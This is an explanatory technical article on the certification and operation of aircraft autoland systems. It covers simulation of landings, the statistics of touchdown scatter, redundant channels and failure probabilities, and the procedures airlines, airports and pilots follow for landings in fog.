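Monte Carlo simulation replaces most of the test flying. The manufacturer builds a mathematical model of the aircraft, its autoland computers, the air and the guidance signal. For each landing, a program picks random values for the aircraft's weight and balance, flap setting, approach speed, wind, runway slope and elevation, and errors in the signal. Moderate winds are picked often and strong ones rarely, to match conditions in service. The program then calculates the aircraft's motion step by step down to the runway and records where the wheels touch and how fast the aircraft is sinking. EASA also asks for the simulation to include small differences between one set of equipment and another. For GLS, the FAA's model adds a jump in the calculated position during each approach, as if a satellite had just risen, set or failed.

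The program can run much faster than real time. If it needs 0.6 seconds for one landing, three million landings take one processor three weeks, or fifty processors about ten hours. The FAA looks closely at how well the model represents the landing gear and the last few feet of the descent, where the nearby runway changes the wing's lift and drag.

Both regulators supply ready-made wind models. Each has a steady wind, a change of wind with height, and turbulence. In the FAA's Model A, the wind at a height of h feet is

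V(h) = 0.204 × V₂₀ × ln[(h + 0.15) ÷ 0.15],

where V₂₀ is the wind at 20 ft and ln is the natural logarithm. With a headwind of 20 knots at 20 ft, the formula gives 29 knots at 200 ft. The aircraft therefore loses 9 knots of headwind in under twenty seconds, and its airspeed drops unless the system responds.

The manufacturer can choose among three such models. In a 20-knot wind, the typical vertical gust is 2.1 knots in Model A but only 1.3 knots in Model C. Model C came from simulator sessions in which pilots tested head-up displays, and its calmer air seemed more representative of Category III approaches. That is plausible for fog, but the FAA also allows Model C for autoland, so a manufacturer can choose the easier test.

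### Checking the simulation against real landings

The manufacturer fits a test aircraft with instruments that record its path, attitude, speed, sink rate and touchdown point, as well as the wind. Engineers then compare these records with simulated landings. EASA notes that programmes have typically used 100 real landings. Some approaches are deliberately flown 5 knots too slow or 10 knots too fast.

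Strong wind is the hardest condition to test because the crew have to wait for it. They aim to land at the full wind limits used in the simulation, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 knots of crosswind and 10 knots of tailwind. If the manufacturer can't find such winds despite its best effort, the FAA accepts four landings in at least 80% of the limit, which is 12 knots for a 15-knot crosswind.

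Four good landings are very weak statistical evidence, since a system that failed half the time would still have a 6% chance of making them. They are useful because each one yields a continuous record of how the aircraft responded, which can reveal an error in the model even when the landing was good. In the wind models, gust strength grows in proportion to wind speed, so going from 80% to 100% of the wind limit increases the gusts' energy by 56%.

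The FAA says simply that the system must be robust near the limit. EASA spells out what that means:

- The four landings must show that the system had control to spare.
- The simulation must agree with them.
- The aircraft's weight and balance must have been close to the least favourable case.
- The simulation must still show a margin at the full wind limit.

EASA's version gives better protection, since it looks for signs that the system is running out of control before it actually does.

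Simulation on this scale works only because the same software flies every landing. When a pilot lands by hand using a head-up display, the FAA normally wants at least 1,000 simulated and 100 real landings, flown by pilots with different levels of experience. The touchdown limits are the same, but with fewer landings, the statistical evidence for a new head-up system is much weaker than it can be for autoland.

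### Uneven ground and high airports

Because the flare relies on the radio altimeter, uneven ground before the runway can disturb it. Both regulators list three profiles, taken from airports where aircraft land automatically:

- a runway with a slope of 0.8%
- a hilltop runway, where the ground climbs at 12.5% until 200 ft before the threshold
- a sea wall, where the ground steps up by 20 ft at 200 ft before the threshold.

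At 140 knots, even a gentle downhill slope of 0.8% makes the runway fall away from the aircraft at 1.9 ft per second, almost as fast as the final descent rate of 2 ft per second in the flare formula given earlier. A system that set its vertical speed by that formula without allowing for slope would take about 23 seconds to flare instead of 9. On an equally steep uphill runway, the flare would last about 6 seconds and the wheels would meet the ground at nearly 4 ft per second.

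The other two profiles cause sudden changes in the radio altimeter's reading. Over the hillside, the reading drops by about 42 ft per second, although the aircraft is descending at only 12 ft per second. At the sea wall, the reading drops by 20 ft at once, when the aircraft is roughly 60 ft above the runway and about to flare.

The FAA also recommends simulating landings at any airport with difficult terrain where airlines intend to use the system. But it checks runways for automatic landing only if they have published Category II or III procedures, according to FAA guidance reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Automatic Landing Operations*. On other runways, pilots must check for themselves that the slope, the ground before the runway and the guidance signal are suitable. A practice autoland on one of these runways in clear weather can therefore involve more unknowns than a landing in fog on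 a runway the FAA has checked.

High airports are a problem because the air is thinner, and an aircraft has to fly faster to get the same lift. At 8,000 ft, an indicated 140 knots is really about 158 knots, and the sink rate on a 3-degree path rises from 12.4 to 14 ft per second. Manufacturers do not have to test at every elevation. After 10 to 15 landings at one airport, they can use simulation to extend the result to a higher one. The regulators give the permitted extension as a table, but a simple formula reproduces it:

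highest approved elevation = 5,500 ft + (tested elevation ÷ 2).

Tests at an elevation of 1,000 ft can support approval up to 6,000 ft, and tests at 5,000 ft can support it up to 8,000 ft. At 11,000 ft the formula gives no extension, and from there up regulators accept only real landings at the elevation to be approved. The simulation must include hot days, up to 40°C above the standard temperature, and low air pressure, both of which thin the air further. If the air on the test day is denser than standard for that elevation, regulators treat the tests as if they took place at a lower airport.

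### How much scatter the box allows

The near and far ends of the box are 200 ft and 2,700 ft from the threshold. An aircraft that lands at 1,450 ft on average is aiming for the middle, with 1,250 ft to spare on each side. Suppose that its touchdowns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of landings fall within one standard deviation of the average. Only one in a million falls more than 4.75 standard deviations beyond it. The largest standard deviation that meets the limit is therefore

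1,250 ÷ 4.75 = 263 ft.

Small changes in where the aircraft tends to touch down have a large effect on how often it lands too long. If the standard deviation of the touchdown point rises from 263 ft to 300 ft, the aircraft lands too long once in 65,000 landings, about fifteen times the allowed rate. If the standard deviation stays at 263 ft but the average touchdown point moves 100 ft further along the runway, the aircraft lands too long at six times the allowed rate.

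The sideways limit is much tighter. An aircraft whose outer wheels are 20 ft from its middle can touch down at most 50 ft from the runway centreline, which allows a standard deviation of about 10 ft in its sideways position. The FAA's 1968 standard, which required 95% of touchdowns to be within 27 ft of the centreline, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 ft.

This calculation also shows why a hundred real landings are too few to establish the chance of landing too long, even if touchdown points follow a perfect bell curve. They give the standard deviation only to within about 15%. If the result is 250 ft, the true value could easily be anywhere from 220 to 290 ft, and the chance of landing too long anywhere from one in 150 million to one in 120,000. Ten thousand simulated landings reduce the uncertainty in the standard deviation to about 1.4%.

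EASA uses the same scatter to work out how much runway an automatic landing needs. The manufacturer takes the average touchdown point, adds three standard deviations and increases the sum by 15%. With an average of 1,450 ft and a standard deviation of 260 ft, this allows 2,565 ft before the aircraft starts to stop. If the total landing distance is longer than for a manual landing, it has to appear in the flight manual.

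The satellite limits work in a similar way. In the FAA's example, the aircraft lands at 1,500 ft on average, with a standard deviation of 220 ft. On a 3-degree path, a vertical error of 10 m in the guidance moves the touchdown point by about 626 ft. If the error brings the aircraft in low, the chance of landing short of the box rises from one in 580 million to about one in 900. To keep the overall chance below one in 100,000, the ground station must miss fewer than about 1% of such errors. The international standard allows only about one miss in 1,600 for a satellite fault that causes this error, so the aircraft passes comfortably. With an error of 5 m, it would pass even if the ground station never detected the fault.

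### The weak point is the tails

All these figures assume that the bell curve holds out to nearly five standard deviations. According to *Flight Technical Error Evaluations for GBAS* (2018), this is the usual assumption in certification, where engineers fit a normal distribution to the touchdown points from the Monte Carlo simulation. Approval depends on the tails, or far ends, of that curve, but its shape is determined by the points near the middle, where almost all of them lie.

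A bell curve fitted to test landings can understate the risk of landing too long. Suppose 99 landings in 100 have a standard deviation of 250 ft, and the remaining one takes place in a condition the system handles less well, where the standard deviation is 400 ft. The overall standard deviation is 252 ft, which is within the limit, and a bell curve with that scatter predicts that one landing in 2.9 million will be too long. The true rate is one in 109,000, which is 26 times higher and breaks the limit. A hundred test landings would include only about one in the difficult condition, and that landing would probably look normal.

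The simplest way to look for such a problem is to run more landings and count the misses without fitting a curve. A million simulated landings would include about nine that were too long. For rarer events, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) recommends importance sampling, which simulates difficult conditions more often than they really occur and then corrects for it. If a condition occurs in 1% of landings, engineers can simulate it in 50% and count each miss there as one-fiftieth of a miss. Engineers can also fit a separate curve to the tails. *Ultra-low risk assessment under the confirmed compliance of automatic aircraft landing characteristics* (Aleksandrovskaya, Ardalionova and Kirillin, 2016) considers two ways of doing this for automatic landings, one of which uses the Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly than that of a bell curve.

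EASA's extra test, in the last column of the table, is also a good defence. The manufacturer holds one variable at its worst value while the others vary normally. If a high landing weight caused the problem in the example, this test would expose it, because the aircraft would land short of the box about once in 1,100 landings instead of once in 100,000. The test is weaker against a problem that appears only when two unusual conditions occur together. The FAA has no equivalent test for normal conditions.

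None of these methods can reveal a danger that is missing from the model. The wind speeds in the FAA's Model B come from about 2,000 landings by British airlines. A wind that occurs once in a thousand landings would appear, on average, only twice in a sample of that size, so the model's rarest winds are largely guesswork. The wind limits reduce this risk, since crews should not rely on autoland in fog when the steady wind exceeds them. They offer less protection against sudden gusts, odd terrain or a disturbed radio signal. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore only as reliable as the model, which real landings have tested mostly in ordinary conditions.

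### As safe as an ordinary landing

Both regulators also set a more general standard. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. The FAA is more specific and compares it with an ordinary landing that a pilot makes by eye, without guidance. This comparison is demanding because a manufacturer cannot justify its system by showing that it performs better than a pilot trying to land in fog.

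Neither regulator attaches an accident rate to this rule, so in practice the numerical limits mostly decide whether a system is accurate enough. They are compatible with the old British target of one fatal accident in ten million landings only because a touchdown outside the box is usually survivable. For an aircraft that only just met every limit to achieve that target, no more than about one such touchdown in forty could be fatal.

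The same rule prevents manufacturers from using the rarity of automatic landings to meet the limits. Suppose that a system landed too long once in 100,000 automatic landings, ten times the permitted rate. If airlines used it for 1% of their landings, it would cause only one such event in every ten million landings overall, which is below the permitted rate, but the system would still fail. A manufacturer can treat strong winds as rare, because they are rare among automatic landings too, but it has to meet the limits across automatic landings alone. Passengers landing automatically in fog face the full risk of that landing, however many other flights land by hand.

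## What happens when part of an autoland system fails near the ground?

After a single failure near the ground, a fail-passive system disconnects harmlessly and a pilot has to take over, while a fail-operational system can finish the landing. Which type an aircraft has depends mainly on how many independent channels it has.

### The same fault at 80 feet

Suppose an aircraft is descending through 80 ft in fog, about ten seconds from touchdown, when a fault in one autopilot computer produces a strong nose-down command. If nothing stopped the command and the aircraft accelerated downwards at 0.2 g, it would hit the ground about 3.4 seconds later, sinking at 34 ft per second, more than three times the usual structural limit. A pilot would have very little time to notice and correct the fault, so both kinds of system must block the bad command automatically.

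The standard system on the Boeing 737-800 is fail-passive. Two autopilots calculate their commands separately, and the system compares them. When one commands nose-down and the other does not, the comparison shows that one is wrong but not which one, so both disconnect. A warning sounds, and the aircraft continues down roughly the same path until the pilot takes control. If this happens at 80 ft, the crew probably cannot see the runway yet, so they go around. If the pilot reacts after one second and then pulls up at 0.2 g, the aircraft sinks another 24 ft before it starts to climb.

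The Boeing 777 has three autopilot computers, so the landing can continue if one fails. A common way to combine three commands is to use the middle one. If the two healthy computers command 1.0 and 1.2 degrees of nose-up elevator and the faulty one commands 15 degrees nose-down, the middle value is 1.0 degrees nose-up, so the fault has almost no effect. Averaging the three commands would give more than 4 degrees nose-down.

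The FAA requires that a fail-operational system, after one fault, still follow the approach path, line the aircraft up with the runway, flare and touch down within set limits. Manufacturers may assume ordinary weather when they show that a system can do this, since a fault and an extreme wind are unlikely to coincide. After the first fault the system is only fail-passive, and a second fault would disconnect it.

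### How manufacturers arrange the channels

A single computer cannot reliably detect its own errors, so even a fail-passive system needs two sets of calculations, and a fail-operational system needs at least three. The table shows the main automatic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | After one fault | After a second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autopilot with a monitor | Airbus A320 showing CAT 3 SINGLE | Disconnects | – |
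| Two autopilots compared with each other | Boeing 737-800, standard system | Disconnects | – |
| Two autopilots, each with its own monitor | Airbus A320 showing CAT 3 DUAL | Landing continues | Disconnects |
| Three autopilots that vote | Trident, Boeing 777 | Landing continues | Disconnects |

A monitor repeats the autopilot's calculation and disconnects the autopilot if the two results differ by too much for too long. If the permitted difference is too small, harmless mismatches will disconnect a healthy autopilot, as happened on the early Trident, but if it is too large, a real fault can move the controls before the monitor reacts. EASA (2022) requires fail-passive systems to detect and correct all but the rarest faults automatically before they significantly affect the flight path.

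With two self-monitored autopilots, the monitors identify the faulty one and the other carries on. Lockheed used a version of this on the TriStar. Throndsen's *Lockheed L-1011 Avionic Flight Control Redundant Systems* describes two computers for each axis of control, each with two calculation channels. Category III landings needed all four channels and two motors per axis, while two or three channels and one motor were enough for Category II.

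The TriStar used three accelerometers and three sources of attitude for each of pitch and roll, but it had only two radio altimeters, two localizer receivers and two glide slope receivers. Each altimeter and receiver had two outputs and checked itself. The designers estimated a less than one in a billion chance that both outputs of a glide slope receiver would be wrong at a critical moment without a warning.

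### Why minor warnings stop below alert height

If a fail-operational aircraft loses part of its redundancy above the alert height, the crew must go around, but below that height they continue the landing. U.S. airlines used an alert height of 100 ft for the TriStar. If one of its two compass systems failed above that height in Category IIIA conditions, the crew had to go around, although Throndsen considered the failure's effect on safety minimal. In tests, the TriStar had landed automatically without automatic yaw control, and the pilot only had to steer after touchdown.

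Below the alert height, the FAA requires the system to suppress any alert that only reports a change from fail-operational to fail-passive. The FAA explained in its 1971 circular that such an alert could confuse the crew when the landing could continue without any action from them.

Suppose each channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If one of three channels fails ten seconds before touchdown, the chance that either of the other two also fails before landing is about one in 1.8 million. An alert at that moment could lead the crew to start a go-around a few feet above the runway, even though the landing is very likely to succeed.

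Airbus uses a similar principle. According to an aircraft manual quoted in the pilots' forum thread *FCOM 4 APPROACH*, the displayed landing capability freezes below 200 ft, so a later fault does not change CAT 3 DUAL to CAT 3 SINGLE. Warnings that need action still work. If the whole autopilot disconnects, a light and a distinctive sound alert the crew immediately.

### How rare the failures must be

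Regulators use "extremely remote" for a failure with a probability of no more than one in ten million, and "extremely improbable" for one in a billion or less. These limits can apply per flight hour or per event, and for autoland it makes sense to count them per landing. The main limits in AC 20-191 are:

| Failure | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| A fault prevents a safe landing or go-around, with no warning | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
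| A fault prevents a safe landing or go-around, but a warning allows the pilot to avoid a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| A fail-operational system stops working below 200 ft, with no warning | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| A fail-operational system stops working below 200 ft, with a warning | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| A fault in a fail-passive system forces a go-around below 100 ft | About 1 in 1,000 |

The last limit is 10,000 times looser than the one above it because the crew of a fail-passive aircraft must be ready to take over, whereas the crew of a fail-operational aircraft may be landing in fog too thick to see the runway. EASA also allows a fail-passive system to drop out below decision height once in 1,000 approaches.

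The calculation covers only the period of the landing when a failure would be most dangerous, which engineers call the exposure time. This period starts at 100 ft and lasts about 12 seconds for a fail-passive system, or starts at 200 ft and lasts about 20 seconds for a fail-operational one. The manufacturer must also account for hidden faults already present when the period begins.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from the general rules for aircraft systems, numbered 25.1309 in both the United States and Europe. The calculation starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faulty systems. The resulting rate of one in ten million per flight hour was divided equally among an assumed hundred kinds of potentially catastrophic failure. The hundred was an arbitrary round number, so the limit is a reasonable way to share out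 risk rather than a measured boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Why two channels are so much better than one

With one failure per channel in 10,000 hours and an exposure of 20 seconds, the chance of losing one particular channel during a landing is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (20 ÷ 3,600) = 1 in 1.8 million.

This is more than five times the one-in-ten-million limit. If the aircraft has two self-monitored channels that fail independently, the chance of losing both is the square of this number, or one in 3.2 trillion. That is about 3,000 times lower than the strictest limit.

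The assumed failure rate may be too low for older equipment. Throndsen reports 60 failures of TriStar yaw-control channels in 30,000 flight hours. Each aircraft had two of these channels, so the rate was about one failure per 1,000 channel hours, ten times the rate assumed here. Even at that rate, two independent channels would both fail in only one landing in 32 billion.

Physical breakdowns also use very little of the one-in-1,000 allowance for fail-passive systems. At the assumed rate, one channel would fail during the last 12 seconds of about one landing in three million. This leaves most of the allowance for false alarms, such as gusts that make two healthy channels disagree. EASA notes that manufacturers may need to measure in flight how often the monitored values come close to triggering a disconnection.

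### How a shared cause defeats the multiplication

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply. The chance of losing both is then at least 1% of the chance of losing one, or one in 180 million. The table compares this with other cases.

| Two-channel system | Chance of losing both during the last 20 seconds |
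|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 3.2 trillion |
| 1% of failures disable both channels | 1 in 180 million |
| 10% of failures disable both channels | 1 in 18 million |
| Failures independent, but one channel can fail unnoticed for up to 500 hours | 1 in 72 million |

Adding a third channel with the same weakness would leave the chance at one in 180 million. To reach one in a billion, the designers would have to ensure that fewer than one failure in 550 affected both channels. Keeping the channels separate can therefore matter more than adding another.

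The FAA's 1971 circular required redundant systems to have "no common failure modes". This is difficult to achieve because channels can share so much:

- EASA counts power supplies and sensors as parts of the landing system, since a fault in either can affect several computers.
- An engine failure can remove a generator and a hydraulic pump as well as thrust. If the autoland controls the rudder, EASA expects it to land or go around after losing any one engine, without the pilot taking over.
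- All the channels follow the same radio beams. EASA requires the automatic go-around to keep working if the ground transmitters shut down completely.
- A gust can make several monitors detect a disagreement at once. EASA requires special precautions to stop redundant channels from disconnecting together.

The last row of the table shows the danger of a hidden failure. If a mechanic tests the second channel every 500 hours, an unnoticed fault will have existed for an average of 250 hours when the test finds it. At the assumed failure rate, the channel would be inoperative on about 2.5% of landings. The crew would believe they had two working channels on those landings but would have only the first.

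Testing both channels automatically at 1,500 ft reduces the chance of losing both to about one in 500 billion, if the test finds every fault. This is an important reason the 777 tests itself before displaying LAND 3. If the safety calculation relies on a check by the crew or mechanics, EASA requires the manufacturer to specify the check and how often to do it.

The TriStar's yaw dampers, which reduced side-to-side swaying, shared computers with the autoland. Throndsen counted about five complete losses of damping in flight. The measured failure rate would predict only about 0.3 losses in the fleet's 80,000 flights if both channels had to fail independently during the same two-hour flight. All but one of the actual losses occurred on aircraft that had flown many times with one channel already out of action. Airlines knew about these faults and were allowed to fly with them, but the faults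 raised the probability of a complete loss just as hidden ones would have.

### How engineers assess the whole system

Rule 25.1309 requires a more systematic search for these problems. Engineers start by listing what the system does and what would happen if each function failed or worked incorrectly. They rate "autopilot disconnects with a warning at 80 ft" separately from "autopilot pitches down without a warning" because the second is much more dangerous. Since 2024 the American rule has explicitly required that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

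Engineers draw a fault tree for each serious outcome, such as "no safe landing or go-around possible". They put the outcome at the top and the failures that could cause it below. They multiply the probabilities of two failures if both must happen to cause the outcome, and add them if either is enough. They also work in the other direction, tracing what each component's failure would do. Ness, Davis and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to digital flight controls for the FAA in *Integrated Assurance Assessment of a Reconfigurable Digital Flight Control System* (1983).

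A fault tree is only as accurate as the failure rates in it, which airlines can check. In 1973 the FAA began requiring airlines newly approved for the lowest Category IIIa visibility limits to compare actual failure rates with the design assumptions. A component that failed too often could lead to a review of the design. Lockheed also set a minimum average life for each important TriStar component. If every component only just reached its minimum, the calculated chance of a disconnection below the alert height would double but remain acceptable.

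Rates for shared causes are much less certain, because an airline may see hundreds of ordinary channel failures without one that disables both channels at the wrong moment. If it has recorded 300 failures with no shared cause, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of failures have a shared cause. The example above needs fewer than 0.18%, so the designers must rely mainly on physically separating the channels and searching in detail for connections between them.

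### Software and dissimilar designs

A software error can defeat redundancy completely. If three computers run the same program with the same mistake, the same inputs can produce the same wrong command in all three, and voting will not detect it. Testing cannot show that the chance of such an error is as low as one in a billion per hour, because even one billion hours is more than 114,000 years.

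Regulators therefore control how companies develop the software. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for software with no effect on safety. At Level A the developer must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and independent reviewers must check much of the work.

Level A also requires the developer to show that each condition in a program's decision can change the result on its own. Suppose the flare starts only if the aircraft is below 50 ft, the radio altimeter is working and the landing mode is active. This decision needs at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

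These levels are not error probabilities. Engineers usually leave software mistakes out of fault tree calculations and rely on the development process to make them rare enough. The one-in-a-billion result therefore covers physical failures and depends on the software working as it should.

Another defence is to use different processor designs, so that a flaw in one is less likely to stop all the flight-control computers. The Airbus A320 has two main types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software, and each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers contains three different processors. These computers carry out the autopilot's commands during an automatic landing.

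Different programs can still share mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers independently write software to the same specification. They ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed in 1,255 of them, far more often than independent errors would explain, because the programmers had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Dissimilar software also offers no protection against a wrong specification. If the specification treats the radio altimeter's reading as height above the runway, every version can go wrong over a steep slope.

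### Where the pilot enters the calculation

The safety assessment can include what the FAA calls "alleviating flight crew actions", which are actions pilots take to limit the effects of a failure. The manufacturer has to list these actions and describe them clearly enough for flight manuals and pilot training, and the list must agree with what happened in testing. If an analysis assumes that the pilot will go around after a warning, the airline has to train its pilots to do so.

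Even for a fail-operational system, the FAA requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and either land or go around if the system fails completely. Either pilot must be able to disconnect it by pushing or pulling the controls with one hand, and the aircraft must not be so far out of trim that it then pitches sharply. The pilot must be able to go around from any height down to touchdown without exceptional skill, strength or alertness. From very low heights, the wheels may touch the runway before the aircraft climbs.

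EASA describes how to test a fail-passive system for failures near the ground. Pilots typically fly ten tests in which the autopilot disconnects below decision height and they go around manually, with extra simulator tests if necessary. If the same failure could also remove the guidance on the pilots' displays, the tests should account for that. The manufacturer must also show that pilots can land by hand with different weights, balances and winds. Any simulator used must show fog realistically. The more likely the autopilot is to fail, the more of these manual landings the manufacturer should test.

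Ten go-arounds can reveal a serious handling problem, but they are too few to measure how often a pilot would fail. Even if all ten succeed, they show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence. The FAA's limits implicitly assume a much better pilot. They allow a fault to be 100 times as likely if the pilot is warned of it, at one in ten million instead of one in a billion. For the risk of a crash to stay the same, pilots would have to recover from at least 99 out of 100 of these faults. Showing that would take about 300 successful attempts in a row.

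A fail-passive system can depend on the pilot even more. If it disconnects once in 1,000 landings and the target is one crash in ten million, pilots can fail in only one of every 10,000 takeovers. But if it disconnects once in three million landings, as in the earlier example, pilots could fail in almost a third of takeovers and still meet the target. A reliable fail-passive system may therefore be safe even with imperfect pilots, but meeting the regulators' limit on disconnections does not guarantee that it is safe.

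Neither regulator sets a required success rate for pilots, though the FAA studied the question for more than five years using pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator, according to *A Final Report of the FAA Low Visibility Simulation* (1989). A later section covers how well people perform this task.

The pilot's role continues after touchdown. EASA requires manufacturers to consider whether a pilot in fog could notice a nosewheel steering fault quickly enough to take over. It also asks for test landings with plausible crew errors, such as uneven braking or the wrong approach speed, because pilots can also cause problems.

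### Using a head-up display as the second system

A hybrid system makes the pilot part of the redundancy by combining a fail-passive autopilot with landing guidance on a head-up display. The autopilot normally lands the aircraft. If it fails at 80 ft, the pilot follows the display's guidance through the flare and touchdown, even without seeing the runway.

Combining two fail-passive systems does not automatically make a fail-operational one, because the pilot needs time to take over and both systems may use the same sensors. If the pilot takes one second to respond to a failure at 80 ft, the aircraft descends to about 68 ft and the pilot has a moment to settle before the flare, but the same delay after a failure at 20 ft falls in the middle of the flare. The manufacturer therefore has to test takeovers with realistic delays and show that the pilot can finish the landing after a failure below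 the alert height, even if the airline's procedures call for a go-around.

The FAA requires these tests with no outside view, with a clear view, and with a view that conflicts with the instruments. It also requires both the autopilot and the display to be reliable, so a very good autopilot cannot compensate for a poor display.

The display can also create a hazard if it gives false guidance during a normal automatic landing, because the pilot may conclude that the autopilot is wrong and take over. EASA therefore requires that a display failure not lead the pilot to disconnect a working autopilot and follow the faulty display.

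## What must the airline, the airport and the pilots do for a landing in fog?

To land passengers in fog, an airline needs its regulator's permission, specially trained pilots and an airport with better equipment than an ordinary approach requires, in addition to a certified autoland system. The FAA compares the aircraft, the crew and the runway's approach system to the legs of a three-legged stool, with the weakest leg setting the limit. If the aircraft and crew qualify for an RVR of 300 ft but the runway supports only 600 ft, the crew need at least 600 ft.

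In Europe, too, an airline needs specific approval to fly a low-visibility operation, which the European Commission's regulation defines as an approach with an RVR below 550 m or a decision height below 200 ft. The approval document gives the lowest decision height and RVR for each aircraft model. Under the accompanying guidance, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022), the captain should check before each such approach that the ground equipment is in the required state, that the airport has put its low-visibility procedures into effect, and that both pilots are qualified. British airlines also need permission from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), under its *SPA.LVO.100 Low visibility operations* (2024).

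### How an airline gets and keeps approval

An American airline with no experience of low-visibility landings must first make 100 landings with the system in Category I weather or better. At least 90 must succeed, and a government inspector should watch at least ten. For the next six months, the airline can land with a runway visual range down to 1,200 ft. It then spends another six months with a limit of 700 or 600 ft before it can go down to 400 or 300 ft. An airline that already has Category III approval may need only 25 landings to add new equipment.

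The 100 landings mainly test the airline's procedures and maintenance, since the manufacturer has already shown that the autoland is accurate. An airline whose true success rate was 85% would have about a one in ten chance of passing. The airline has to record why each unsuccessful approach failed, because the cause may lie outside the aircraft. For example, controllers may have turned the aircraft towards the runway too late for it to settle on the beams.

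For at least a year after approval, the airline sends the regulator a monthly count of satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches, and lists the airport, aircraft and reason for each unsatisfactory one. If a fault forces the crew to intervene below 100 ft in weather worse than Category I, the airline must report it as soon as possible. EASA also asks airlines to record roughly where each aircraft touched down. These records can reveal a problem with one runway or one aircraft, but they cover too few landings to confirm the one-in-a-million limits used in certification.

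Each aircraft must also keep its own Category III status. The FAA usually requires one satisfactory use of the system, or a satisfactory ground test, every 30 days. Good results from the rest of the fleet do not normally count, so a fleet of 50 aircraft needs about 600 checks a year. The FAA prefers airlines to use the system rather than test it on the ground, and fog is too rare to provide enough opportunities, so crews make many automatic landings in good weather. An aircraft with a recurring fault loses its status until mechanics have verified the repair.

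Pilots train for fog mainly in simulators. To qualify, an American pilot must make at least one automatic landing to a complete stop and one go-around started at or below the decision or alert height. Training also covers go-arounds so low that the wheels may touch the runway, landings at the wind limits and, unless the rollout system is fail-operational, steering by hand in fog after touchdown. Refresher courses can spend less time on normal autolands, which pilots see at work, and more on failure messages, which they seldom see. In *AMC2 SPA.LVO.120(b) Flight crew competence*, the UK CAA expects pilots to finish their training and checks before they fly approaches in fog, with some credit for experience on similar aircraft.

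### What the airport has to provide

According to EASA, one aim of the European rules that took effect in 2022 is to make suitable airport equipment, information and procedures available. The most important item is a better ILS. A Category I ILS only has to guide the aircraft to a point, usually 200 ft above the runway, where the pilot can see the runway. For an automatic landing, the localizer must also be accurate along the runway.

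For Category II and III landings, the FAA requires an instrument landing system whose signal engineers have assessed to at least 3,000 ft beyond the threshold. An aircraft that touched down at 1,450 ft would pass that point about seven seconds later, still moving fast, so a full automatic rollout needs a good signal farther down the runway. Where the signal is good enough for touchdown but not for an unmonitored rollout, the lowest permitted runway visual range is 700 ft.

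A Category III ILS must also respond faster to its own faults. International standards require the monitor on a Category III localizer to act within two seconds of a fault. A faulty Category I localizer may transmit for up to ten seconds, which is longer than the whole flare.

The runway needs approach lights, bright edge lights, and lights set into the surface along the centreline and in the touchdown zone. Standby power for the runway lights should take over within one second. In that time, a landing aircraft travels almost the full distance of the lowest permitted RVR. Sensors near the touchdown zone, the middle and the far end of the runway measure the RVR. Taxiways need special lighting too, often including stop bars, which are rows of red lights where pilots must wait.

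The effect of a ground equipment failure depends on the approach's decision height. Under EASA's guidance, losing the standby ILS transmitter rules out an approach with no decision height, where the aircraft depends entirely on the signal, but does not affect one with a decision height of 50 ft or more. Losing the approach lights rules out an approach with a decision height above 50 ft, but does not affect one with no decision height, because the pilots do not have to see the lights. If the crew learn of a failure only after descending below 1,000 ft, the captain can decide whether to continue.

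### Keeping the radio beams clear

Large metal objects reflect radio waves. If an aircraft taxis near the localizer aerials, an approaching aircraft receives the reflection along with the direct signal, and together they can shift the apparent centreline. Deep snow near the glide slope mast can also disturb the glide slope beam.

Under the international scheme, vehicles and aircraft must stay out of a critical area close to the aerials whenever the ILS is in use. A larger sensitive area around it needs protection only in low visibility. This protection is a central part of an airport's low-visibility procedures, which EASA requires for every low-visibility approach and for take-offs with an RVR below 400 m. Aircraft waiting to take off usually have to stop further from the runway than in clear weather.

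An aircraft that has just landed can also disturb the beam until it leaves the protected area, and it taxis slowly in fog. A departing aircraft can disturb the beam as it flies over the localizer aerials at the far end of the runway. Controllers therefore leave wider gaps between aircraft. With 3 nautical miles between arrivals flying at 140 knots, one aircraft lands every 77 seconds, or about 47 an hour. If the gap has to double to 6 nautical miles, the rate falls to about 23 an hour. Fog can badly delay flights even when every aircraft can land automatically.

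### What the two pilots do

European rules require at least two pilots for a Category III approach. The "pilot flying" manages the autopilot and is ready to take over, while the "pilot monitoring" checks the instruments and calls out anything unusual. Some airlines use a "monitored approach", in which the co-pilot supervises the descent on instruments while the captain looks for the lights and then takes charge of the landing.

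Before the descent, the pilots brief each other on the lowest usable RVR, the decision or alert height, what they must see, and what each will do if something fails. They also check their seat height, because a pilot who sits too low sees less of the ground ahead. Suppose the nose hides everything more than 15 degrees below the horizontal. From an eye height of 60 ft, the nearest ground the pilot can see is 68 m ahead. If a low seat reduces the angle to 12 degrees, that distance grows to 86 m. The extra 18 m is enough to hide at least one centreline light, since these are typically 15 m apart.

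At about 1,500 ft, the pilots check the landing mode on the display. If a 777 shows LAND 2 instead of LAND 3, it has lost its fail-operational capability. The FAA does not intend crews to switch to the higher fail-passive limits partway down. They should go around, and can then begin a new approach with those limits.

At 1,000 ft, a European crew must stop descending if the latest RVR is below their minimum. If the fog thickens after that, they can continue to the decision height. The American rules also allow a crew to continue after a report of too much crosswind, provided they confirm before touchdown that the wind is back within limits.

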